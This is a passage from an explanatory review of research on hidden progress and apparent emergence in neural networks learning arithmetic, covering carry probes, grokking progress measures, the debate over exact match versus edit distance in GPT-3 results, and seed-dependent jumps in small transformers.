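Gopalani and Hu call such a result a partial solution and found others in several tasks. For example, a model that had to rearrange a list first learned to output the right numbers in the wrong order. A finer score is enough to reveal a partial solution during a plateau. The attention measurements are stronger evidence of hidden learning because they also show progress towards outputs that the model still gets wrong.

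### Carries in binary arithmetic

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for intermediate results that a model learns to compute before they improve its answers. They did 18,544 training runs on ten tasks. Two of the tasks were adding and multiplying binary numbers written with the lowest bit first. The others were a majority vote, two optimisation problems on sequences and five problems on graphs, such as finding the shortest path.

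Six of the ten tasks showed a slow phase followed by a fast one. On the addition task, the loss stayed roughly constant and then suddenly fell almost to zero. On the multiplication task, it declined gradually before it fell steeply. These curves compare the best models at different amounts of computation, but the curves for single training runs had similar shapes.

To find out what the models had learned in the slow phase, Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal state. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and compared it with a probe on an untrained network of the same design. In both arithmetic tasks, probes could detect carries at the early answer positions, which hold the lowest bits, before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

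They suggest that the features have little effect on the loss because getting one part of the calculation right doesn't prevent a wrong output. Binary addition is an extreme case. Each answer bit is the parity of three bits: the two input bits in its column and the incoming carry. If the model uses only the carry, 0 and 1 remain equally likely, and the loss stays at 0.69. Using both input bits without the carry hardly helps in the higher columns, where a carry comes in about half the time. In decimal addition, using the column's own two digits removes 70% of the loss, so carries probably have less time to develop without affecting the loss.

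Naidu and colleagues then tested whether trained models use these features. They altered the internal state so that a probe could no longer predict the bit from it. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with removing a random direction from the state.

| Task | Carry removed | First number's next bit removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 16 bits | −41.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Addition, 32 bits | −50.4 points | −92.7 points |
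| Addition, 64 bits | −75.1 points | −6.4 points |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | −20.3 points | −0.05 points |

Removing the carry does damage, but exact match exaggerates it. In the 2025 version of the paper, removing the carry during 16-bit addition raised the mean loss per token from almost zero to 0.031. At that loss, at most 4.5% of tokens can be wrong, so the 41-point fall must refer to whole answers. A model with no information about carries would have a loss close to 0.69 on most bits, so the altered model must have kept most of that information elsewhere in its state.

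The removals also took place in models that had already learned the task, so they don't show that the carry found during the plateau later became part of the solution. Many quiet features became harder for the probes to detect after the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues think the models may have switched to a different representation.

The probes' results may also have a simpler explanation. The probe reads the state at an answer bit and predicts the carry out of that bit's column. If the column's two input bits are *x* and *y* and the answer bit is *z*, there is a carry out exactly when *x* + *y* − *z* is greater than zero. A linear probe can do this calculation itself, so it could find the carry as soon as attention had brought the two input bits to the answer bit's position. This would still be progress of the kind that Gopalani and Hu measured, but the model wouldn't yet be computing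 carries.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, probed a model trained to read a number in base 8 and halve it if it was even, or triple it and add 1 if it was odd. A probe could read one of the carries perfectly from the trained network, but also from an untrained network and from the raw input digits, so this result didn't show that the model had learned the carry. The leading digit of the answer was a better test. Probes got it right 61% of the time from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained network and 94% after 2,000 training steps. The model had therefore learned something useful about that digit long before it generalised to new numbers, at about step 44,000.

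Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested how useful the internal states were. At different points in training, she froze the half of the model that reads the input and trained a new output half on top of it for 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 30% when the input half came from step 2,000, 33% from step 10,000, 60% from step 50,000 and 82% from step 100,000. Although the leading digit was easy to detect by step 2,000, much of the useful change came later, some of it after the model had generalised. This test used a single training run.

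### Progress measures in modular addition

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, introduced the idea of hidden progress for networks that learn the parity of a few bits in a longer string. The networks learned abruptly, but the paper's theory shows that training continually strengthens the solution while the loss and error rate stay flat.

Nanda and colleagues were the first to find progress measures by reverse-engineering a trained network. Their main model learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It showed grokking, so its training loss fell early while its loss on unseen pairs plateaued.

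The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle. For two inputs *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* with a sum of terms of the form

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113.

Every term is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The network uses only five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues turned this into two measures that they could apply to earlier versions of the network:

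- Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only the terms with these five frequencies. It falls as the general solution improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output scores lose these five frequencies. It rises as the model comes to rely on them instead of on memorised answers.

During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model memorised its training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The loss on unseen pairs dropped only after pass 9,400, when weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) removed the memorised answers.

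Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is a gradual strengthening of the general solution rather than a sudden shift. Their method of measuring one part of a solution separately from the model's performance also works for models that train on new sums at every step, though their three phases don't carry over directly.

### Gradual inside, abrupt outside

A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when an internal measure changes gradually. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the solution formed over thousands of passes, but accuracy on unseen pairs still jumped.

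The two-part circuit described earlier, with a loss of ½(1 − *ab*)², shows how this can happen. While the strength of each part grows tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss falls by only 2%. Over this period, the strength would rise in almost a straight line on a logarithmic axis but look nearly as flat as the loss on an ordinary one. The choice of scale can therefore make internal progress look smooth or sudden, just as the choice of metric can for performance.

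Internal changes can also be abrupt. Baherwani and colleagues followed one output bit in the parity task and saw two attention heads switch from nearly uniform attention to the correct inputs within about 500 steps, as the loss on that bit dropped. Gopalani and Hu's measure pools the attention of all output positions, so it could change gradually even if individual positions changed quickly at different times.

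Progress measures can also mislead because they rely on hindsight. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues did this with their five frequencies. But almost any path looks like progress when measured against its endpoint. A random walk has no goal, yet in many dimensions the cosine similarity between its displacement after *t* steps and its final displacement after *T* steps is about √(*t*/*T*). The similarity reaches 0.5 a quarter of the way through and rises smoothly to 1.

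Restricted loss is less open to this objection than plain similarity, because it measures how well part of the network solves the task. Gopalani and Hu's measure mostly avoids the objection because the task determines which two inputs each output needs. Naidu and colleagues looked for carries, which likewise come from the standard method of addition. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers measures that require no analysis of the task and reports that they also reveal hidden progress, but it is less clear how they relate to any particular algorithm.

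The hardest test for a progress measure would be to predict when the loss will drop in a new run. Nanda and colleagues write that they can't do this, because they don't know what level their measures have to reach. Naidu and colleagues suggest that probes could warn of an approaching jump, but they don't use them to make forecasts.

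## GPT-3 arithmetic: a jump in exact match and a gradual change in token edit distance

A dispute about much larger models also concerns hidden progress. Researchers in that dispute compare finished models of different sizes instead of stages of one training run, and GPT-3's arithmetic became the standard example.

### From 8% to 80%

In 2022, Wei and colleagues took part of their evidence for emergent arithmetic from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. The ability to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers appeared only in the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

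The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites Ganguli and colleagues (2022), who reported that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues checked whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance, and because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right.

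### The argument from a smooth curve

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such a jump doesn't require an abrupt change in the models. Their argument has three premises:

1. The error on a single token falls smoothly as models get larger.
2. Exact match on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly *p*^*L*, where *p* is the probability of getting one token right.
3. A small test set records a small accuracy as zero.

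To illustrate the first premise, they use a power law of the kind that researchers have measured for the overall loss of language models. For a model with *N* parameters, the loss per token is

ℓ(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *c* > 0 and *α* < 0,

so the probability of a correct token is *p*(*N*) = exp(−ℓ(*N*)). The two scores are then

exact match ≈ *p*(*N*)^*L*

token edit distance ≈ *L* (1 − *p*(*N*)).

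Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The table gives the results of both formulas for one-token and five-token answers.

| *p* | Exact match, *L* = 1 | Edit distance, *L* = 1 | Exact match, *L* = 5 | Edit distance, *L* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.20 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.05 | 77.4% | 0.25 |

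On five-token answers, raising the per-token accuracy *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 percentage points to exact match, and raising it half as much again, from 0.8 to 0.95, adds 45. Edit distance falls in proportion to the increase in *p* both times.

The third premise matters most for weak models. With *p* = 0.2, exact match on five tokens is 0.03%, so a model would get no correct answers on a 1,000-question test 73% of the time.

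The figures for three-digit addition allow a rough check of the formulas, which together give

−ln(exact match) = *L* (*N*/*c*)^*α*.

This quantity is 4.61 at 1% accuracy and 2.53 at 8%. The GPT-3 models with those accuracies have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, so *α* is about −0.91. Extending the curve to 175 billion parameters gives an accuracy of 79%, compared with the measured 80%. (Using 6 billion instead of 6.7 billion for the smaller model gives 72%.) The jump from 8% to 80% is therefore about what a smooth curve through the two smaller models would give, although three points from one task can't establish a law and the calculation was made after the result was known.

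Under these formulas, exact match also delays the rise without making it steeper. Multiplying the loss by *L* has the same effect as making the model smaller by a factor of *L*^(1/|*α*|). On a logarithmic size axis, the exact-match curve for five tokens is therefore the single-token curve shifted right, here by a factor of about six in model size. On both curves, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over a 30-fold increase in size. This rise can look like a jump if researchers have only one or two models in that range.

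### Four models and two tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two worked examples followed by a new question, either the product of two two-digit numbers or the sum of two four-digit numbers.

Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the average distance fell gradually with model size. The distance was also roughly proportional to the length of the answer, as the formula implies.

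On larger test sets with newly generated questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance on both tasks, and exact match fell roughly geometrically with answer length.

They also used a list of cases that Wei had compiled by hand to check which metrics produced the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench. Only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This partly answers the point about classification tasks, because the metric has a threshold even though the answer is a single choice.

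For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, which depends on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. According to the survey, this comparison covers only three tasks, one of which showed no jump under the original metric either.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. If most tasks that improve gradually also use exact match or multiple-choice grade, the count is weak evidence about what causes the jumps. The experiments on fixed outputs are better evidence, since only the metric changes. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported cases appear to come from the analysis.

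### Errors near carries

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real token errors are neither independent nor equally likely, and work on addition shows where they depart from *p*^*L*.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) models a carry as a noisy estimate that the network rounds down to a whole number. Without noise, the estimate for a column is the total of the digit sums of the lower columns, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100 and so on. The error rate varies greatly from digit to digit as a result. For the hundreds digit of 445 + 555, the total is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00, so the carry is 1, but any downward error turns it into 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the network gets this carry wrong half the time. For 421 + 333, the total is 0.54, and the network would get the carry wrong about twice in a million sums.

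In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested independence more directly. They asked commercial models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and looked at close carries, meaning columns with a total of 9 or 10. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with the same probability *q*, it correctly answers a sum that has *n* close carries with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. On sums with 15 close carries, the number of carries that models got right before their first mistake roughly followed this rule. Google's Gemma 3 27B fitted it best, while several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

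About one column in five is a close carry. If these columns occur independently, average exact match on *d*-digit sums is (1 − 0.2*q*)^*d*, which still falls geometrically with length. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula can therefore have the right shape even though errors are unlikely in most digits.

The formula fits misalignment errors less well. In these errors, a model shifts one of the numbers by one or more places before adding, which can make most of the answer wrong. Bie and colleagues found that most models' wrong answers formed two clusters, one with small edit distances, mainly from close carries, and one with large edit distances, mainly from misalignment. A misaligned answer can add dozens of edits but is only one wrong answer under exact match. Average edit distance could therefore improve greatly because a model stopped misaligning numbers, even if its accuracy at carrying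 changed little.

Errors in multiplication seem to follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) applied the noise model for carries to products of two-digit numbers, and it fitted worse than a constant error rate.

### Four points on a curve

Four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and the reported jumps occur between these two sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* finds the edit-distance curves irregular for several answer lengths and criticises the lack of a statistical test of the formula's fit.

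The survey's other complaint is that the plots for the larger test sets have a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. But Schaeffer and colleagues used these plots to show that small models score above zero, which a linear axis would hide. If errors are independent, an exact match of 10% on a five-token answer corresponds to a per-token accuracy of *p* = 0.63, so per-token accuracy improves much less than exact match does.

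Having so few models weakens the evidence for both a jump and a smooth curve, and Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent emergence. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that testing more model sizes might produce a smooth curve, but argues that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part. This objection is strongest when small models really score zero. The extrapolation for three-digit addition worked because an accuracy of 1% differs from zero, and a larger test set can reveal such differences.

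In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) used 56 models from many families and still saw a sharp rise on BIG-Bench arithmetic under a continuous metric. The next section covers results of this kind.

The survey also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps automatically. They used a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and according to the survey they required it to exceed 100. The survey suggests that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. But the survey's own example of a jump, with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, scores only 8.5, so even the looser limit would exclude it. The 92% figure doesn't depend on this threshold, because it comes from the hand-made list.

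### What an edit measures

Token edit distance does not account for place value. The survey's example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer if each digit is a token, but it is off by 7,000.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with 100 + 278, which equals 378. An answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. But edit distance doesn't measure how numerically close an answer is, because 376 and 978 are both one edit away from 378.

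Token edit distance doesn't always count wrong digits. With one digit per token, if the correct answer is 13579 and the model writes 35791, every position is wrong, but the distance is only two because moving the 1 from the start of the correct answer to the end takes one deletion and one insertion. Tokens can also contain several digits, so one edit can replace several wrong digits. Ni (2026) explains in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that common tokenisers may treat 12345 as one token but split 12346 into 123 and 46.

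The best reply is that the argument only needs a score that rises with the chance of getting each token right, so edit distance can work even if it doesn't measure arithmetical skill. Exact match also ignores place value. Per-digit accuracy would work better, because it doesn't reward shifted digits and shows which digit places a model has learned.

Bolton and colleagues measured relative error, the size of the mistake divided by the correct answer, which takes place value into account. The small open model Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of products exactly right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. But a model that always got the last digit of a six-digit product wrong would look almost perfect by this measure.

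Wrong digits can also contain information that none of these scores measure. When the same model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was off by an even number 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. The model seems to have computed whether the digit was odd or even without computing the digit itself correctly. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and did not appear in the Llama and Gemma models tested.

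### Predicting the whole answer

Edit distance also predicts exact match poorly on some tasks. Wu and Lo found only a weak correlation between the two on BIG-Bench's word-unscrambling test. Edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, while exact match showed the usual late jump.

That test doesn't involve arithmetic, but the same problem can occur in arithmetic. If five-digit answers need one digit replaced on average, independent errors would give 33% exact match. Exact match could actually be anywhere from 0%, if every answer has one wrong digit, to 80%, if one answer in five has every digit wrong. In the multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues, exact match was far lower than independent errors would give.

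In Ni's tests of 44 number tasks, the choice of metric changed which model scored higher. At operand lengths within the benchmark's normal range, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on exact match, 82.2% to 76.6%, but scored slightly lower on digit match, 88.2% to 89.5%. If digit match is an average over questions, GPT-5.4 got about 55% of the digits right in its wrong answers, and Claude about 34%. Because their wrong answers differ in this way, no single curve can convert digit match into exact match for both models.

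Wei defends exact match mainly by arguing that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38 and have no use for 37. Wei also argues that partial credit would be arbitrary and that researchers tend to optimise whatever a benchmark rewards. These are good reasons to report exact match, but they don't show that the model changed abruptly, since a model that gets 95% of digits right may have improved steadily and still be useless for accounting.

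The disagreement about prediction is harder to settle. Wei granted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say which metrics will jump or when.

Wu and Lo later offered some evidence that the rise in accuracy can be predicted. Using models below the point where accuracy takes off, they fitted a continuous score separately on easy and hard questions, extended the fits to larger models, and converted the result back to accuracy. On BIG-Bench arithmetic, this method captured the accelerating rise. However, it wasn't a true forecast, because they located the take-off point from the finished curve and chose the shapes of their fits after seeing the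 patterns.

### The dispute and the models in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers were debating more than the choice of metric. According to the survey, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Performance changed continuously with model size, though it did not always improve. This supports the view that abilities change gradually with scale, but pooling many model families can hide jumps that occur at different sizes, just as averaging over digits can hide separate drops in loss.

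Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that researchers cannot tell whether an ability is emergent from a smooth or steep curve alone. They also need to find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour. The survey adopts this standard and notes that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

Meanwhile, the models have become much better at arithmetic, especially when they can work through a problem before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) measured exact match on the first 15 significant digits of each answer:

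| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% |

More reasoning raised GPT-5's exact match on multiplication by almost 84 points. If all answers had 15 digits and errors were independent, digit accuracy would have risen from 88% to 99.9%. The formula *p*^*L* therefore still matters for recent models, because long answers require extremely high accuracy on each digit.

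Long sums remained difficult for the models that Bie and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes with 20-digit numbers. But accuracy didn't always fall as the numbers got longer. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser groups digits in threes.

Newer models do better on shorter problems. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplication questions, five times each, with factors of up to nine digits. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The test is small, and its longest question, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a well-known product that models may have memorised.

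### From model size to training steps

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about models of different sizes. Applying it to a learning curve means replacing the number of parameters with the number of training steps. Two of the premises hold after this change. Exact-match accuracy is still the product of the digits' probabilities (exactly under sampling, by the chain rule), and small accuracies still measure as zero on a small test set.

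The remaining premise, that the error on each token falls smoothly, needs separate evidence, because the power laws behind it describe loss averaged over large amounts of varied text. For small transformers trained on arithmetic, the digit curves from Nanda and Lieberum and from Zhao and colleagues are evidence against this premise, since the loss on a single digit often plateaus and then drops quickly.

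The argument therefore explains only part of the jump in exact match during such a run. Exact match does not show the model's early progress on individual digits, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the final rise reflects a real drop in the loss on the last digit.

Edit distance may not be smooth either. In the earlier example, where a model learns six digits one after another and its accuracy on each rises from 10% to 99%, the expected number of wrong digits falls from 5.4 to 0.06 in six equal steps. The decline looks gradual only if those steps overlap.

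The decoding method can also create a jump in accuracy during training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learned multiplication from a mixture of examples with and without written working. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included working, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero throughout pre-training, then rose to 100% during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Greedy decoding may have hidden an existing ability. A model that wrote out its working in 10% of samples and was right whenever it did so would score about 10% with sampling, but could score zero with greedy decoding, which favours the more common format of answering without working.

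There is some evidence that model size and training time have similar effects in large language models. According to the survey, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points in training. On four benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems, performance stayed near chance until the pre-training loss fell below a threshold, and loss predicted performance largely regardless of model size. But pre-training loss averages over too much text to show how a model learns a single digit.

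The sharp digit curves also raise a question about the GPT-3 results. Suppose there are four models of increasing size, and each has learned one more digit of a five-digit answer than the next smaller model and guesses the rest at random.

| Digits mastered | Average number of wrong digits | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

Across these hypothetical models, the number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, and exact match rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The improvement would look smooth in both of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, even though each digit went from being guessed to being learned between one model and the next.

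Measuring accuracy at each digit position would distinguish this case from one in which all digits improve together. Koyejo described such a test to Quanta Magazine, asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The published GPT-3 curves instead show average edit distance for each answer length, so they can't show whether individual digits improved gradually.

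## Jumps that remain when the metric is continuous

In small transformers, the loss on a single digit often drops quickly after a plateau, which suggests that exact-match scoring isn't the only cause of the jumps. Other researchers have also reported jumps that they don't attribute to scoring, but they don't all mean the same thing by a jump. Some follow one model through training, while others compare finished models that differ in size, random seed or amount of training data.

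### Carry cases in a smooth loss curve

Nanda and Lieberum speculated that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for such drops by training a three-layer transformer on three-digit addition for 10,000 steps and tracking the loss on each of the 5,000 answer digits in 1,250 test sums.

They first grouped digits whose losses fell at similar times. The groups largely matched the digit positions, but they didn't separate digits that receive a carry from digits that don't. At most 51% of the digits in any group received a carry, which is close to chance because about half the columns above the units receive one. Timing alone may not separate the two cases, because their losses fall together if the model learns to recognise both equally well.

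Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each loss by direction in weight space. This space has one axis for every parameter, so each training step moves the model from one point to another. A direction is a fixed combination of parameter changes. Their method, called POLCA, has three steps:

1. Every 200 training steps, find the direction in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, at right angles to the directions already found. This gives 50 directions.
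2. For each answer digit *x* and direction *b*, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along *b*. This is roughly the slope of the loss along *b* times the distance moved along *b*, or ⟨*b*, ∇L(*x*)⟩ × ⟨*b*, *θ*ₜ₊₁ − *θ*ₜ⟩, where *θ* stands for the parameters. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature.
3. Add up these contributions over training, then group the digits whose running totals have similar curves, separately for each direction.

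For example, suppose the loss on a digit has a slope of −2 along *b*₁ and +1 along *b*₂. If the model moves 0.3 along *b*₁ and 0.2 along *b*₂, the contributions are −0.6 and +0.2. The ordinary loss shows only the net fall of 0.4.

One direction produced a group made up of digits in the thousands place, and another produced a group in which 90% of the digits received a carry, whatever their position. The table compares POLCA with other ways of splitting the loss. It gives the highest share of carry cases in any group and the share of groups whose main change came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened.

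| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carry cases | Groups with a late change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss split by POLCA's directions | 97% | 36% |

Even random directions separate carry cases fairly well, so splitting the loss matters more for separating them than choosing the right directions. The choice of directions matters much more for finding late changes.

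The evidence that these changes are abrupt is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a change by comparing how much a curve moves in the 100 steps before and the 100 steps after each point, then picking the point where the difference is largest. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 36% tells us when the curves bend most but doesn't measure how sharply.

A group of carry cases also doesn't prove that the model learned to detect carries along that direction. Suppose moving along a direction makes the model more likely to add 1 to every column. The loss then falls on digits that receive a carry and rises on the others. POLCA discards digits whose loss rises along a direction, so mostly carry cases would be left. In a similar experiment on English text, Kangaslahti and colleagues found pairs of groups whose curves mirrored each other, as such a shift would produce.

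"Abrupt" here refers to training steps within a single run. The curves don't use exact match, but someone who attributes the jumps to the metric could still argue that the model's actual loss on these digits is smoother than the split curves. A projected loss is one component of a calculation, and other components can cancel it out before it affects any answer. An intervention would be more convincing, such as blocking movement along the carry direction and checking whether the model still learns to carry, but the paper doesn't report one.

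### Two hundred runs at each size

A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Most graphs of performance against model size use one run per size, so they can't show how much performance depends on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models at each size on addition. The models wrote the digits of their answers in reverse order and saw extra tokens marking which digits belong to the same column. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

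At many model sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one with low exact-match accuracy and one with high. The most common result jumped from low to high as the models got larger. Average accuracy rose more gradually, and so did the share of runs that scored above 20%, apart from a sudden increase between two and three layers.

A gradual change in this share can look like a jump. Suppose there are five model sizes, and the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 41% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeds, and a 2% chance that all five models succeed or all five fail. With hundreds of runs per size, the success rate would rise in roughly equal steps.

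This account differs from both sides of the earlier debate. According to Zhao, Qin and colleagues, individual models either learn the skill or fail to learn it, so the jumps aren't just an effect of scoring. But size only changes the odds of learning the skill and never guarantees it, so one failed run doesn't show that a model is too small. GPT-3's published results cover only one model at each size, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise from 8% to 80% would recur with other seeds.

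A model may still need a minimum size to succeed. Highly successful runs first appeared with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, and immediately formed a separate cluster. Many individual runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so using a single run per size would tend to overestimate the minimum.

Larger models can even look worse on average when fewer of their runs succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. Accuracy among successful runs kept rising, so the average fell at first because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

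To check whether exact match created the clusters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced it with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test questions:

error = mean over questions of max*ᵢ* L*ᵢ*.

The largest loss on any digit of an answer is a continuous metric, but unlike the mean loss over tokens, it doesn't dilute a failure on a single digit. If one digit of a 41-digit answer has a loss of 4.6 and the rest have none, the mean is only 0.11. The runs still formed two clusters when measured by largest loss.

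A defender of the metric explanation can object that this score is almost as strict as exact match. If each of 41 digits independently has a 5% chance of a large loss, 88% of answers contain at least one, compared with only 4% if the chance is 0.1%. Models' scores could therefore cluster near either end of the scale even if their per-digit error rates were spread out evenly. Plotting the loss at each digit position for all 200 seeds would show whether the clusters exist there too.

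This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which each answer is a single letter. Zhao, Qin and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They did this 80 times and retrained each version on a mixture of news text and 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Some versions scored near 0%, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. The loss on the answers also formed separate clusters, although the training loss formed only one. However, the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, which takes little reasoning.

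In these experiments, the abrupt changes occur across model sizes and between seeds. In the addition experiment, all the models had converged on numbers of the lengths seen in training, and the split appeared on longer numbers. Seeds may matter much less for addition at those training lengths, since they barely affected the drops in the four-number experiment.

### Different seeds, different training steps

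Baherwani and colleagues found that seeds also affect when a skill appears during training. They used ten versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the training step varied by seed.

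In the plotted run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. The attention patterns changed at the same time. When the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, this produced most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the new attention patterns caused it.

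A jump in the probability of the correct token is weaker evidence of an abrupt change than a jump in the loss, because probability can make steady progress look sudden even though it is a continuous metric. If the loss falls from 9.2 to 6.9, 4.6, 2.3 and 0.1 at successive checkpoints, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9. The loss falls by about the same amount each time, but on a linear axis nearly all the rise in probability comes at the end. A plot of the log probability would show whether the model was improving before the jump.

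### Filling in a table of sums

Lee and colleagues found a jump with reversed output along a different axis, the amount of training data. To explain it, they compared learning to add with filling in the missing entries of a table.

Take a table with *n* rows and *n* columns in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is *i* + *j*. If *N* is the column of numbers from 1 to *n*, and **1** is a column of ones, the table is

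*M* = *N***1**ᵀ + **1***N*ᵀ.

The first term repeats the row numbers across the table, and the second repeats the column numbers down it. Each term alone gives a table whose rows are all multiples of a single row, so each of these tables has rank 1. Their sum therefore has rank at most 2. Its first row (2, 3, 4, …) isn't a multiple of its second (3, 4, 5, …), so its rank is exactly 2, however large the table is.

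A table this regular can be filled in from a few known entries, because any three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. For instance, given 3 + 5 = 8, 3 + 9 = 12 and 7 + 5 = 12, the entry for 7 + 9 must be 12 + 12 − 8 = 16. Each new entry can then serve as a corner of other rectangles.

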